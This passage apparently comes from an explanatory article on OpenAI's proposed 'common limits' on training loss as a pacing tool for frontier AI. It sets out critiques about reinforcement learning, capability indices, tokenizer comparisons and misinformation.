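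*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. This is again the problem of forecasting the consequences of a predictable loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit could still be useful without such predictions because it would give developers a reason to stop and test.

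Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of Ganguli's co-authors in 2022, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage when it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good outputs. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

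A limit based only on loss would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 alike, despite their different capabilities. The Rupture Brief gives GPT-4o and o1 the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a margin of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

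Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 120 bits. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens, its cross-entropy is 1 bit per token and its perplexity is 2. If the other divides it into 160 tokens, its cross-entropy is 0.75 bits per token and its perplexity is 1.68. The second model looks better only because it uses smaller tokens. Developers could correct for this by measuring surprise per character, but they would still need to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training.

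The proposal was designed to keep people in control of very capable AI, and it would be a weak tool for limiting misinformation. Loss on computer code gives little direct evidence of how well a model writes a news story or a political message. It also doesn't capture the effects of post-training, which Hackenburg and colleagues found mattered more than scale to how persuasive the leading models were.

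Perplexity was more useful for forecasting misinformation when models still made obvious mistakes. As loss fell across the eight versions of GPT-3, readers found it harder to tell that the articles were machine-written. A limit meant to prevent convincing machine-written news would have had to be set within that range. By late 2026, AI companies were discussing limits on models far beyond that range, while anyone could download a model fluent enough to write propaganda.
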